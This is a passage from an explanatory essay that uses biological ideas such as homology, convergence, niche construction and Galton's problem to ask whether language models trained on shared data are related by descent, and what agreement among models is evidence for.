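The larger comparison covered 111 open models and 45 closed ones. The method mostly grouped them by family, with clear clusters for Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom. The distances also helped to predict standard benchmark scores for held-out families, with an average correlation of 0.68 between predicted and true scores.

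The most relevant result for shared data is that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models came out close together in the tree, although different organisations had built them. Yax and colleagues point out that each was trained on its own version of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Three smaller GPT-3 models were nearby, which the researchers take as a hint that those were trained on Common Crawl too. The cluster is a real family if shared data counts as ancestry, and otherwise a group of unrelated models trained under similar conditions.

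The tree can't settle this, because neighbour joining returns a tree for any table of distances, including one of the distances between cities. In the example above, the similarity would be 0.84 whether model 2 began with model 1's weights, learned from the same text, or came to prefer tea for some other reason. Yax and colleagues themselves describe the clusters as showing evolutionary trajectories "or at least their training similarity".

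Biologists can partly avoid mistaking convergence for common ancestry by building trees from stretches of DNA that selection hardly affects, where separate lineages are unlikely to make the same changes for the same reason. PhyloLM has no equivalent, because it compares next-token probabilities, which training optimises. Choosing prompts on which models disagree makes the method more sensitive but doesn't remove the problem.

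### Later work on model lineage

Newer methods are better at detecting known relationships. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 305 models the same 600 prompts, converted each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compressed each model's lists into 128 numbers. They trained a classifier to separate pairs of models with a documented relationship from random pairs. It was correct about 92% of the time, compared with 74% for a classifier based on PhyloLM's distances. Prompts made of random words worked at least as well as real questions. This is some evidence for inheritance, since few developers train a model to respond well to strings of unrelated words.

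The classifier also predicted relationships missing from the team's records, which come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Wu and colleagues found public documentation that confirms some of them, and they defend others on the ground that the two models belong to the same family and are "thus likely related". One such pair is Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They have different numbers of weights, so neither can simply have started as a copy of the other, but their developer may have used much the same data and methods for both. "Related" here covers common data as well as common weights, and whether it should is the point in dispute.

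Even where descent is certain, it doesn't explain every similarity. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) compared metadata, such as licence, language and task, from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Models from the same family tree had more in common than random pairs, but siblings (two models fine-tuned from the same parent) were more alike than parent and child.

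Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, with models resembling their parents more than their siblings. If each child changed 10% of its traits at random, it would match its parent on 90% of them and its sibling on only about 81%. Siblings can match more closely than that only if they tend to change in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues found such trends, such as a shift from multilingual models toward English-only ones, and suggest that the market or developers' habits cause them. Some of the similarity therefore arose after the lineages split, so a tree built from metadata would run into the same difficulty, even though metadata doesn't measure what a network has learned.

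PhyloLM's similarity is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, solve this by using training examples as markers. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the examples it trained on, and models further down the line tend to keep part of this increase. For a task $\tau$, they measure

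$$\delta_\tau(f \to m) = \text{average over examples of } (S_m - S_f),$$

where $S$ is the average log-probability per token that a model gives to the correct answer. Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a model on summaries and then fine-tunes the result on mathematics. Compared with its parent, the child is better at the mathematics examples and about the same on the summaries. In the reverse direction the difference is negative, and this shows which is the parent.

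When the team used the actual training examples, the method found the right parent for 74% of models, compared with about 17% expected from guessing in most of the trees. It requires knowing the original model and the full list of fine-tuning tasks, and it assumes that every model except the original has a parent in the set. A model fine-tuned separately on the same examples could show the same increase without being a descendant.

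Ogawa and colleagues count one model as the parent of another only if the second started from the first's weights. They treat shared examples as evidence of descent, not as descent itself. This definition is narrower than the one in *PhyloLM* and would exclude two networks that share only a corpus, but it fits the evidence that some traits pass most readily between models with the same starting weights.

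### Pretraining as a kind of evolution

Another argument for ancestry compares pretraining itself with evolution. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution built in the ability. On Karpathy's account, pretraining is the practical substitute, giving a model enough built-in knowledge and intelligence for later training to work.

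Patel objected that evolution doesn't pass on knowledge. He argued that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so it must pass on something more like a method of learning. Karpathy accepted much of this and replied that during pretraining a network both learns facts and develops general procedures for solving problems. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core".

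In this comparison, later versions of the model inherit the pretrained weights. The corpus shaped those weights, so it looks more like the environment of the model's ancestors than like an ancestor. But Karpathy also insists that developers are not building animals, because their models learn by imitating people's documents. In an essay that lnebres quotes in *speaking with ghosts*, he calls the models "imperfect replicas". A replica has an original, which suggests ancestry, so his remarks can support either reading.

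Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, based an experiment on the comparison with evolution. They trained a small language model on a large corpus, removed the weakest 20% of its connections, and reset the remaining weights to a fixed size, keeping only their signs. They repeated this until about a quarter of the connections remained. They then started a new model from this wiring pattern and trained it on 100 million tokens, roughly as much language as a child hears by age ten. It predicted text better than an ordinary dense network trained on the same small corpus, while a network with equally few connections in a random pattern did worse than both.

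The new model inherits only the wiring pattern from the earlier ones. The large corpus affects it only through their training, as past environments affect an animal through its genes. Kotar and Tuckute describe standard networks as having no inherited constraints. On that view, two ordinary networks with random starting weights share no ancestry, whatever they trained on.

### AI systems as cultural descendants

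Some writers claim more broadly that AI systems descend from humanity through culture. The roboticist Hans Moravec did so in *Mind Children* (1988), long before language models existed. He described a growing body of cultural information in nervous systems, libraries and computers, and predicted that it would eventually pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. A later book, quoted in an AbeBooks listing, describes machines that learn our skills and share our goals and values.

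In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) describes a distant future in which machines would often redesign themselves but would rarely alter a core "constitution" of general principles. Former companies would probably keep much of corporate law, and former humans would probably remain decent. These constitutions would evolve by Darwinian selection and play the role of DNA.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that the word "descendant" applies literally to AI systems. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own and their descendants' behaviour, and says that most of these have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. He lists laughter, friendship, art, markets, law and democracy among the things AI systems receive. His essay *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defines descendants more generally as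 later things that are caused by earlier, similar things and have a similar tendency to cause more of them.

By this rule, two models trained on human text are siblings, and much of their similarity is inherited. But the rule is very broad. Hanson accepts that a novel is a descendant of its author, and that a pebble is a descendant of another pebble that knocks it in the same direction. He distinguishes such cases by how many features they inherit and how long the lineage can continue, so we can tell little about how much two things have in common just from knowing that they are related by descent in his sense.

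One reader of the essay replied that biologists use "gene" and "descendant" almost entirely for DNA and biological offspring. Birdsong is a good answer to that, since biologists already study inheritance without DNA. Another reader objected that AI systems don't think as people do and that their brains don't work like ours. This objection matters more for comparing neural networks. Moravec and Hanson list skills, values, laws and habits, all of which people can pass on through behaviour and writing. The platonic representation hypothesis is about the internal encoding a network develops to reproduce such things, and neither Moravec nor Hanson claims that machines inherit that encoding.

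## Biological categories between ancestry and environment

Two young birds of the same species that learn one tutor's song each develop their own brain circuits for singing it, but they build those circuits with much the same genes. Similarly, engineers often give two networks the same architecture, so each learns its own weights within a layout that neither had to learn. Biologists have several categories for similarities that are partly inherited and partly separate in origin, and some of them fit a shared corpus better than plain homology or convergence does.

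### Parallel evolution and shared architecture

Several groups of crustaceans separately turned their front walking legs into feeding limbs, using developmental pathways they had all inherited. Powell and Mariscal (2015) take this example from Gould in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*. They distinguish such repetition, where inherited machinery makes a trait easy to produce, from what they call true convergence. Ears are closer to true convergence. A drum-like ear evolved more than twenty times in insects, and vertebrates have a similar one that develops by radically different means.

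Geographic separation doesn't show which kind of repetition has occurred. Anolis lizards on different Caribbean islands evolved nearly the same range of body types, with longer legs in open habitats and shorter ones on branches. Some biologists and philosophers have treated the islands as independent experiments. Powell and Mariscal object that the lizards on every island started with nearly the same developmental system, and this may explain why they kept evolving the same forms.

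Two *PolyPythias* runs of the same size are like two of these islands. By the usual definition, lineages evolved a trait independently if they didn't inherit it from a common ancestor. A stricter definition, which fewer biologists use, also requires that they didn't inherit the machinery that produces the trait. The two runs meet only the usual definition, because they have the same architecture and tokenizer.

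A shared architecture can make one solution much easier to reach than others. Convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, apply the same small filter at every position in the image, so a filter that learns to detect edges detects them everywhere. A network with separate weights for each position would have to learn the same detector separately at each one. If two convolutional networks both have edge detectors, the reason may be partly this design and partly that images contain many edges.

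But some shared machinery has little to do with the trait in question. The gene Pax6 helps to start eye development in both mice and flies. *Primer and interviews* describes an experiment in which researchers switched on the mouse gene in fly larvae, in tissue that would normally form other body parts. The tissue grew extra units of a fly's compound eye, so the mouse gene evidently triggered eye development without determining what kind of eye would form. Powell and Mariscal therefore don't think that sharing Pax6 makes complex eyes in distant animal groups mere repetition. Their test is whether the inherited machinery causes the particular features that the two traits share.

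The same test applies to networks. If engineers replace a component in one of two networks and the networks remain as similar as before, that component played at most a role like that of Pax6 in eye development. Experiments that vary the architecture can test components one at a time.

Philosophers disagree about how sharp the boundary between parallel and convergent evolution is. Pearce (2012), in *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution*, argues that two attempts to draw a sharp line both fail, and that biologists can accept grey areas. Pearce still finds it useful to distinguish a trait from the developmental mechanisms underneath it, as Gould did. Comparisons of neural networks probably have to allow for grey areas too. Two language models may differ in size and layer layout but use the same tokenizer and loss, so it makes more sense to ask how much machinery they share than whether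 they share any.

### Deep homology

Inherited machinery can also be much older than the traits it builds. The lineages of insects and vertebrates separated more than 500 million years ago. Both groups have limbs, but their last common ancestor probably had none, since the animals between them on the family tree lack comparable structures. *Fossils, genes and the evolution of animal limbs* (Shubin, Tabin and Carroll, 1997) describes strikingly similar genetic systems for laying out the two kinds of limb. Cells in the rear half of a fly's developing limb produce a signal from a gene called hedgehog, and cells at the rear of a chick's limb bud produce one from a closely related gene, Sonic hedgehog. If researchers activate either gene at the front as well, the animal grows mirror-image limb parts.

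Biologists call this deep homology, meaning that homologous genetic apparatus builds limbs that are not themselves homologous. Shubin and colleagues consider two explanations. Insects and vertebrates may have separately recruited the same genes for limbs, which would be a remarkable case of convergence. Alternatively, their common ancestor may already have used these genes together to shape some other outgrowth of the body wall, and later lineages used the system for wings, fins and legs. Shubin and colleagues develop the second explanation.

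Simulations in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* suggest that lineages could also arrive at similar genetic programs without an ancestral structure of this kind. The model has 50 regulatory genes, whose activity levels form a list $X$. A matrix $C$ gives the effect of each gene on each trait, and selection favours a target set of traits $z$, so a perfectly adapted organism satisfies

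$$CX = z.$$

In an example with only two genes, whose activity levels are $x_1$ and $x_2$, selection on one trait might require $x_1 + x_2 = 10$. Levels of 9 and 1 then work as well as 5 and 5, so separate lineages can stay different. If selection on a second trait also requires $x_1 - x_2 = 2$, only levels of 6 and 4 work. The full simulations followed 20 lineages at a time. When the lineages started with different activity levels, they generally ended up more alike when selection acted on more traits.

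This is close to the multitask scaling hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, in which each added task rules out some of the remaining representations. It also shows how much that argument depends on shared machinery. All the simulated lineages had the same 50 genes with the same effects, and when the researchers let the effects evolve too, lineages under complex selection stayed more different. In the two-gene example, a lineage whose second gene is twice as strong would need levels of 6 and 2 to produce the same traits.

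Real networks never have just one solution in this sense, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the output unchanged. These swaps don't affect similarity scores such as the neighbour score, so two networks with different weights can still count as perfectly aligned.

### Collateral evolution and the corpus as a common pool

Separate lineages can come to share the same gene variant in three ways. First, the same mutation may happen more than once. For example, insects from four different orders can feed on poisonous plants such as milkweed partly because the same change occurred separately at one position in one of their proteins. Second, the lineages may inherit the variant from an ancestral population that already had it. Third, one lineage may acquire it from another by interbreeding. The second and third cases are called collateral evolution.

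Stickleback fish are the standard example of variants from an ancestral population. Sticklebacks in the sea have rows of bony plates along their sides, and many populations that settled in fresh water lost most of these plates. In nearly every case that geneticists have examined, the freshwater fish had the same old variant of one gene, which is also present at low frequency in marine sticklebacks. Only one population had a new variant of its own. House mice are an example of the other route, interbreeding, because some of them inherited resistance to the poison warfarin from ancestors that bred with another mouse species.

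A corpus works somewhat like the stickleback's marine population. Fish entering a lake don't have to wait for a useful mutation if some of them already carry one. Similarly, a network trained on text that includes Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes doesn't have to discover the proof. If two models both give it, they probably learned it from the same pool of text. Gene variants and proofs can also improve with use. Variants that selection favoured in the past sometimes pick up further mutations that make them work better, and generations of teachers have shortened and clarified Euclid's argument.

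The method for detecting collateral evolution also carries over to neural networks. A variant can look identical whether it arose twice or spread by interbreeding, so geneticists look at the DNA around it. A variant that spread by interbreeding brings neighbouring DNA with it, and the history of that DNA doesn't match the family tree of the rest of the genome. Similarly, two models that produce a proof with the same odd notation probably learned it from the same documents, whereas two that produce it in unrelated notation might have derived it separately.

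The comparison fails at the point where a variant enters the lineage, because a stickleback that inherits the low-plate variant gets a working piece of DNA, while a network trained on Euclid's proof gets only the text, not weights that encode it. Collateral evolution therefore describes shared content fairly well, especially passages that models can recite, but it explains little about how models encode that content. The sea also supplies stickleback variants without determining which of them succeed in a lake, whereas a corpus both supplies the variants and determines which succeed.

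Some engineering practices are much closer to interbreeding. Developers often build a model that can read images by attaching an existing image encoder to a language model. If two teams use the same encoder, their models share a component that neither team trained, even if the language models have separate origins. Developers also merge models by averaging their weights.

### Inherited environments

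Beavers live in ponds that earlier beavers made. A dam can outlast its builders, and it changes which traits help later beavers survive, from social behaviour to disease resistance. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) defines niche construction as the process by which organisms modify their own and one another's evolutionary niches. The biologist John Odling-Smee introduced this term and "ecological inheritance", which means that descendants receive an environment their predecessors have altered.

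People do the same through culture. Dairy farming created conditions in which adults who could digest milk did better, and gene variants for that ability spread. Nobody disputes that niche construction happens, but Laland and colleagues acknowledge that biologists disagree about whether it is an evolutionary process in its own right and whether evolutionary theory has to change to accommodate it.

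Human writing fits this category closely. It is a set of conditions, as in the environment reading, but earlier learners created those conditions, as in the ancestry reading. Laland and colleagues describe three criteria biologists use to identify evolution by niche construction: an organism must significantly change its surroundings, the change must alter the selection pressures on some recipient, and the recipient must evolve in response. Writers change the stock of text, the text determines which predictions lower the loss, and the network's weights change in response.

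The recipient of a modified environment doesn't have to belong to the species that modified it. Young beavers inherit a pond from their own species, but frogs live in beaver ponds too, and if two frog species adapt to pond life separately, their similarities are convergent. A language model trained on human writing is more like the frog, because people wrote the text, not earlier language models. Later models start to resemble young beavers once their training text includes output from earlier models.

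A training corpus is a constructed environment that serves as both a selective niche and a developmental niche, two concepts distinguished in *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction*. The selective niche is the set of conditions that determine which competing types in a population do better. The developmental niche is the set of resources that an organism needs in order to develop at all, such as the mounds in which brush turkeys incubate their eggs.

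### Developmental systems theory

Some theorists would reject the choice between ancestry and environment. Developmental systems theory treats development as the rebuilding of a life cycle from many kinds of resources. Griffiths and Stotz, in *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory*, list genes, nests, parental care, habitats and cultures among these resources, without dividing the list into heredity and environment.

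Parents make some of these resources, such as milk. Others depend on a whole group, like the flock that young cowbirds need to develop normal behaviour. Still others merely persist, like the territory a male scrub jay takes over from his father. Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray argued in 1994 that building a nest, repairing an old one and moving into a hole in a tree are fundamentally similar, because evolution may explain the bird's relationship with the nest in all three cases.

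Applied to networks, this theory treats the corpus, the architecture, the starting weights and the loss alike as things that training needs, so nobody has to decide whether the corpus is really an ancestor. Timing also matters in the theory. Griffiths and Stotz trace part of the theory to the psychobiologist Gilbert Gottlieb, who held that a factor's effect depends on when the developing organism encounters it. Likewise, the effect of a batch of text depends on what the network has already learned. This is one reason the *PolyPythias* runs could differ, since each used the same documents in a different order.

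Shea (2011) reports in *Developmental Systems Theory Formulated as a Claim about Inherited Representations* that critics often dismiss developmental systems theory as true but not new, because biologists have long known that development requires more than genes. A similar complaint applies to neural networks. Everyone agrees that a network needs both a corpus and an architecture, and listing them together doesn't explain why two particular networks are alike.

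In 1996 Kim Sterelny, Michael Dickison and Kelly Smith kept the broader view of inheritance but were more selective about what counts. They suggested adding some non-genetic items to the class of replicators, the things that evolution copies. Griffiths and Gray answered that this leaves out resources that merely persist. A successful family of jays doesn't produce more copies of its territory, yet the territory can help explain the family's success. The distinction between what is copied and what merely persists is still useful for a corpus. People copy sentences, and a popular phrase becomes more common in later text, but photographing a mountain doesn't produce another mountain.

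Shea proposes that only some non-genetic resources play the special role that genes play, which Shea calls inherited representation. A textbook seems a better candidate than a rainfall record, because someone wrote it to pass on what they knew. Shea's version is more helpful than the original theory for comparing networks, because it allows parts of a corpus to be inheritance and other parts to be environment.

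### One feature at several levels

Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs but analogous as wings. Powell and Mariscal note that a structure can also be convergent in its overall form but homologous in its tissues, proteins or genes. *Conservation and co-option in developmental programmes* distinguishes historical homology, in which species inherited a trait from their common ancestor, from generative homology, in which they build the trait with the same inherited genetic mechanisms, whether or not they inherited the trait itself.

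Suppose two language models, trained from different seeds on the same web pages, each contain a feature (a pattern of internal activity) that appears whenever the text is in French. How to classify this similarity depends on exactly what the two models share.

| What the models have in common | Closest category |
|---|---|
| They continue French text with the same idioms | Cultural inheritance from French writers |
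| They have an internal feature that separates French from other languages | Convergence, since each developed the feature separately |
| They compute the feature with the same arrangement of layers, from the same tokens | Generative homology, and so parallel evolution of the feature |

If the second model had started with the first one's finished weights, the feature itself would be homologous too.

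Many disagreements about shared data may come from switching between these rows. As with the songbirds, models can get their idioms from a common source and still develop the feature separately.

How surprising a shared trait is also depends on how specifically it is described. Powell and Mariscal compare insulation, which many animals evolved, with blubber, a specific kind of insulation that far fewer evolved. Any two models that handle several languages probably distinguish French from English somehow, so finding this in both is unsurprising. It would be much more surprising if both placed Haitian Creole at the same distance from French, and this would give a researcher more reason to look for something specific in the text or the architecture that produced the match.

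### Four kinds of training data

The categories are easier to apply once a corpus is divided by where its contents came from.

| Shared material | Closest category | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument readings and photographs | Common environment | People choose what to record, and often add labels |
| Human writing | Inherited environment, with collateral evolution for shared passages | The writers were not earlier networks |
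| Text generated by another model | Cultural ancestry, as with birdsong | Each new model has to develop its own weights |
| Copied weights | Homology | Later training can create new similarities |

Of the kinds of training data, instrument readings are most like the sea in the dolphin example. A thermometer's readings aren't copied from an earlier learner, so two networks that learn the seasonal cycle from them are responding to the same weather. If both networks train on the same file, however, they also learn the same thermometer's errors, so readings from two thermometers in different towns would be a clearer case of common environment. Photographs are less like the sea because they also reflect photographers' choices, such as putting the subject in the middle of the frame. When photographs come with labels or captions, the networks are also learning from human writing. An image classifier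 may separate wolves from huskies as much because the labels do as because the animals differ.

Human writing is harder to classify because it covers such different things. A table of tide heights records measurements, while a proverb mostly repeats what earlier speakers said. Both are part of the environment that writers left behind, but if two networks agree about the proverb, it is almost entirely because of what people wrote, whereas the tides would have been the same whoever recorded them.

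Training data most resembles ancestry, short of copied weights, when another model generated it. Two new models trained on one older model's answers can pick up its favourite phrases and its mistakes, as young songbirds with the same tutor learn its song. If developers keep only the answers that pass a test, such as computer code that runs correctly, the older model supplies the variants and the test selects among them. Two new models may then both write correct code partly because of the test. Web pages now mix human and generated text, often without labels, so developers may not know how much generated text their corpus contains.

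Of the four, only copied weights carry over the internal encoding directly, so homology fits them best, though it applies only to what survives further training. If two teams start from the same weights and each trains further on a large amount of medical text, both models may develop disease features that the original lacked. Those features are a case of parallel evolution, because each model developed them separately from the same inherited weights.

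A single model can also have more than one line of descent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* notes that organisms with several systems of inheritance may have several kinds of parent. Mameli (2005) distinguishes vertical inheritance, which stays within one biological lineage, from horizontal inheritance, which usually crosses between lineages. When a developer fine-tunes one company's open model on answers from another company's model, the new model inherits its weights vertically from the first and some of its behavior horizontally from the second. A family tree based on weights could therefore place it differently from one based on outputs.

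## What agreement among models is evidence for

If ten networks trained on one corpus share a feature, how many cases they count as depends mainly on what a researcher wants to learn from them. It depends little on whether the corpus is labeled a common environment, which would seem to make them ten cases, or common ancestry, which would seem to make them only one.

### From the world to the corpus to the networks

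People observe the world and write about it, developers collect some of that writing into a corpus, and training turns the corpus into weights. Each network starts from its own seed, while engineers usually give all of them the same architecture. Network $i$ is therefore a function of three things:

$$M_i = f(C, A, S_i).$$

Here $C$ is the corpus, $A$ is the architecture together with the training settings, and $S_i$ is the seed. The state of the world, $W$, doesn't appear. A fact about the world can affect the network only through the corpus or the engineers' choice of design.

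Someone who already had the whole corpus and knew the architecture would therefore learn nothing more about the world by examining the networks. Information theorists express this with mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$:

$$I(W; M_1,\dots,M_n \mid A) \;\le\; I(W; C \mid A).$$

The $A$ after the bar means we take the architecture as known. The limit is a case of the data processing inequality, which holds that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The right-hand side doesn't contain $n$, so the limit is the same for any number of networks.

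The inequality depends on two assumptions. The seeds must be unrelated to the world, which is safe to assume when a random number generator picks them. The networks must also learn only from the corpus, which is false for many commercial models because companies train them further on people's ratings or let them search the web. Any such material has to count as part of $C$.

An architecture can also carry some information about the world. Convolutional networks, for example, treat every part of an image alike. But every network with that design has the same assumption built in, so training more of them doesn't add to the information the architecture provides.

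Suppose everything in a corpus about the date of a battle comes from one encyclopedia, which is right about such dates 80% of the time. If one network trained on the corpus gives the date as 1412, the encyclopedia probably does too, though the network may have garbled it. If a hundred networks give 1412, the encyclopedia almost certainly does, but confidence that the battle took place in 1412 still can't rise above 80%.

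The inequality limits what the networks contain, but people may still use a trained network to find a pattern that no reader of the corpus had noticed, since nobody can read 300 billion tokens.

### Galton's problem

Anthropologists met this difficulty in the nineteenth century when they compared societies, because societies that got a custom from the same source are not separate cases of it. The difficulty is now called Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who was present in 1888 when Edward Tylor presented *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*. The paper, published the next year, applied a new comparative method to laws of marriage and descent.

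Linguists face the same problem when they compare languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) points out that two languages may share a feature because both inherited it from a parent language or because neighbours borrowed it. Standard statistical tests are unreliable in both cases because they assume independent observations. This lack of independence is called Galton's problem, and it can arise from any common source, including a common ancestor.

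Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, showed how badly the problem could mislead biologists. Suppose a biologist plots brain size against body size for eight species that are really four pairs of close relatives. The plot has only about four independent points. In a worse case, forty species form two groups of twenty close relatives each, and the number of independent points is closer to three than to forty. A standard test then finds a significant relationship between the two traits even though neither group shows one on its own.

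Random sampling doesn't solve this. If two species each gave rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species, a biologist who drew fifty of the 200 at random would still have, in effect, only two independent observations.

Felsenstein's remedy was to analyse differences between relatives. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split, so differences from separate pairs are independent of each other. The difference between two runs with the same corpus and architecture depends only on their seeds, so a researcher would have to compare runs on different corpora to learn what the corpus contributed.

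Felsenstein allowed one exception, for traits that respond to present conditions almost instantly, so that ancestry no longer affects them. This seems to favour treating shared training data as a common environment, since a network with random starting weights starts with no inherited behaviour. For such traits, biologists could look for a relationship between the trait and the environment across species. That comparison requires several environments, so it can't be made among networks trained on one corpus. Felsenstein also warned that even in this case, two traits might be correlated only because of a common environmental factor.

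### The effective number of cases

The loss of independence can be calculated. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes the errors of a group of language models with a shared part and a private part:

$$Z_j = \sqrt{r}\,U + \sqrt{1-r}\,\xi_j.$$

The factor $U$ is common to all the models, $\xi_j$ is noise that belongs to model $j$ alone, and each has a variance of 1. The correlation between any two models is then $r$. The average of $n$ models has a variance of $r + (1-r)/n$, while the average of $n$ independent cases would have a variance of $1/n$. The models are therefore worth

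$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent cases. Twenty models with $r = 0.9$ count as about 1.1. With $r = 0.5$ they count as 1.9, and with $r = 0.1$ as 6.9. Adding models helps less and less, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$.

The same formula applies whether $U$ stands for something the models inherited or for a demand they all faced. If a common ancestor and a common environment produce the same correlation, they reduce the effective number of independent cases by the same amount, so calling the corpus an environment doesn't raise that number.

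What agreement among models is evidence for depends on whether $U$ is part of the question. If a researcher asks whether a particular corpus reliably produces a trait, the corpus is fixed and its effect is the thing under study, so the private noise is the only source of error. That noise is independent from seed to seed, so twenty runs are twenty replicates, at least for that architecture. If nineteen of them develop the trait, the answer is clearly yes.

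When agreement among models is used as evidence that the world contains some structure, peculiarities of the training corpus are a source of error, and training more networks on the same corpus doesn't reduce it. The table shows how much evidence twenty networks provide about the world, assuming that corpus differences account for 90% of the variation and that the corpora are independent.

| How the twenty networks were trained | Effective number of cases |
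|---|---|
| Twenty runs on one corpus | 1.1 |
| Ten runs on each of two corpora | 2.2 |
| Four runs on each of five corpora | 5.4 |
| One run on each of twenty corpora | 20 |

The ten *PolyPythias* runs at each size are therefore good evidence about how training on that collection of English documents affects a network of that size. They are much weaker evidence about English, and weaker still about whatever the documents describe. Real corpora also overlap, so models trained on nominally different ones are rarely as independent as assumed in the table.

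Powell and Mariscal make a similar point about evolution. They treat convergence as a natural experiment, and argue that the variables it has to control depend on the hypothesis. They also think that a few highly independent repetitions can outweigh many dependent ones. Flowers specialised for beetle pollination evolved more than twenty times, and ant mimicry evolved more than seventy times in insects and spiders, but these traits depend on beetles and ants, which might easily never have evolved. Vessels for carrying water evolved far fewer times, yet Powell and Mariscal consider them better evidence of what life elsewhere would be like, because the physics of water is the same everywhere.

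A feature that appears in a thousand networks trained on web pages could depend on some habit of the people who write web pages. Comparing the networks would not reveal this, because they were all trained on text that reflects the same habit.

### Darwin's principle

Researchers can also reason in the other direction, from a similarity to its source. Darwin held that similarities are evidence of common ancestry but that adaptive ones are "almost valueless", because unrelated animals may adapt to similar conditions. The philosopher Elliott Sober calls this Darwin's principle. His *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* contrasts the tailbones of humans and monkeys with the torpedo shape of sharks and dolphins. Tailbones are useless to humans, so it would be odd for humans to have them without an ancestor that had a tail. A torpedo shape is useful to any fast swimmer, so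 unrelated animals could each evolve it.

The argument rests on the law of likelihood, which says that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. Suppose that a species has a given trait with probability $p$. If two species copied their traits faithfully from a recent common ancestor, both have the trait whenever the ancestor did, which also has probability $p$. If they arose separately, the probability that both have it is $p^2$. A match is therefore

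$$\frac{p}{p^2} = \frac{1}{p}$$

times likelier under common ancestry. For a trait with $p = 0.1$ the ratio is 10, and for one with $p = 0.95$ it is only about 1.05.

Copying is rarely perfect. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, extend the calculation to an ancestor that lived a time $t$ ago. In their simplest model, with $\lambda$ as the rate at which the trait changes, the ratio becomes

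$$1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-2\lambda t}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, it starts at 10, drops to 5.5 when the exponential term reaches one half, and approaches 1 for very distant ancestors.

Sober and Steel also found that Darwin had overgeneralised. When selection pushes species toward a new trait, a match is weaker evidence of common ancestry than a match in a neutral trait. But selection can also preserve an existing trait. The genetic code is useful, since an organism whose code changed would probably die. Yet the fact that almost all organisms share it is excellent evidence of common ancestry, because selection preserved the ancestor's version and many other codes might have worked. In one of Sober and Steel's models, a match in a trait preserved this way can favour common ancestry up to 5.5 times as strongly as a neutral match. That model has 100 equally likely states, and the trait changes half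 as fast as it would without selection.

A match can even favour separate origins. Sober and Steel construct a case with three possible states in which selection works differently in two lineages. One lineage readily evolves state 2 from state 1 but not from state 3, and the other readily evolves it from state 3 but not from state 1. If they shared an ancestor in state 1 or state 3, only one lineage would be likely to reach state 2, whereas two separate ancestors could each start in the state that favours this change. With the starting probabilities Sober and Steel chose, the probability of a match in state 2 is about 0.02 under common ancestry and 0.26 under separate ancestry.

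Helgeson (2016), in *Modus Darwin Reconsidered*, objects that these calculations depend on choices nobody can justify. In Helgeson's example, a bone measures 1 cm in one species and 4 cm in another. If the possible lengths run from 1 to 10 cm, the difference favours neither common nor separate ancestry. If they run from 1 to 5 cm, it favours separate ancestry, and if they run from 1 to 15 cm, it favours common ancestry. Nothing in biology fixes the range. The calculation also needs an estimate of how long the species have been evolving, and respectable nineteenth-century estimates of geological ages differed by more than a factor of one hundred.

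Helgeson doesn't think Darwin argued this way. The remark about adaptive characters comes from a discussion of classification, where all the species share an ancestor and the question is which of them split most recently. That kind of comparison is more robust, since in Helgeson's calculations the ranking of three possible family trees stayed the same when all the time spans were stretched or shrunk together.

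Both objections matter for networks. Applying the $1/p$ rule requires an estimate of $p$, the probability that a network trained on unrelated text would have the trait. For an internal representation, that estimate is close to guesswork, since nobody can list the representations a network might have developed. A relative claim is easier to defend, for example that two models resemble each other more than either resembles a third. Multiple-choice answers avoid part of the difficulty because the list of possible answers is fixed.

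### Errors that models share

Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence that two models share a source. If 95% of capable models would answer a question correctly regardless of their training data, two correct answers raise the odds of a common source by a factor of only 1.05. If both models instead give the same wrong answer, one that only 1% of models would give independently, the odds rise by a factor of about 100.

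Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

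However, models can agree at a high rate without a common source. If every Helm question had one tempting wrong option that attracted three quarters of all wrong answers, and the other two split the rest evenly, models that chose independently would agree about 59% of the time when both were wrong, which is almost exactly the observed rate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and attributed this partly to attractive wrong options.

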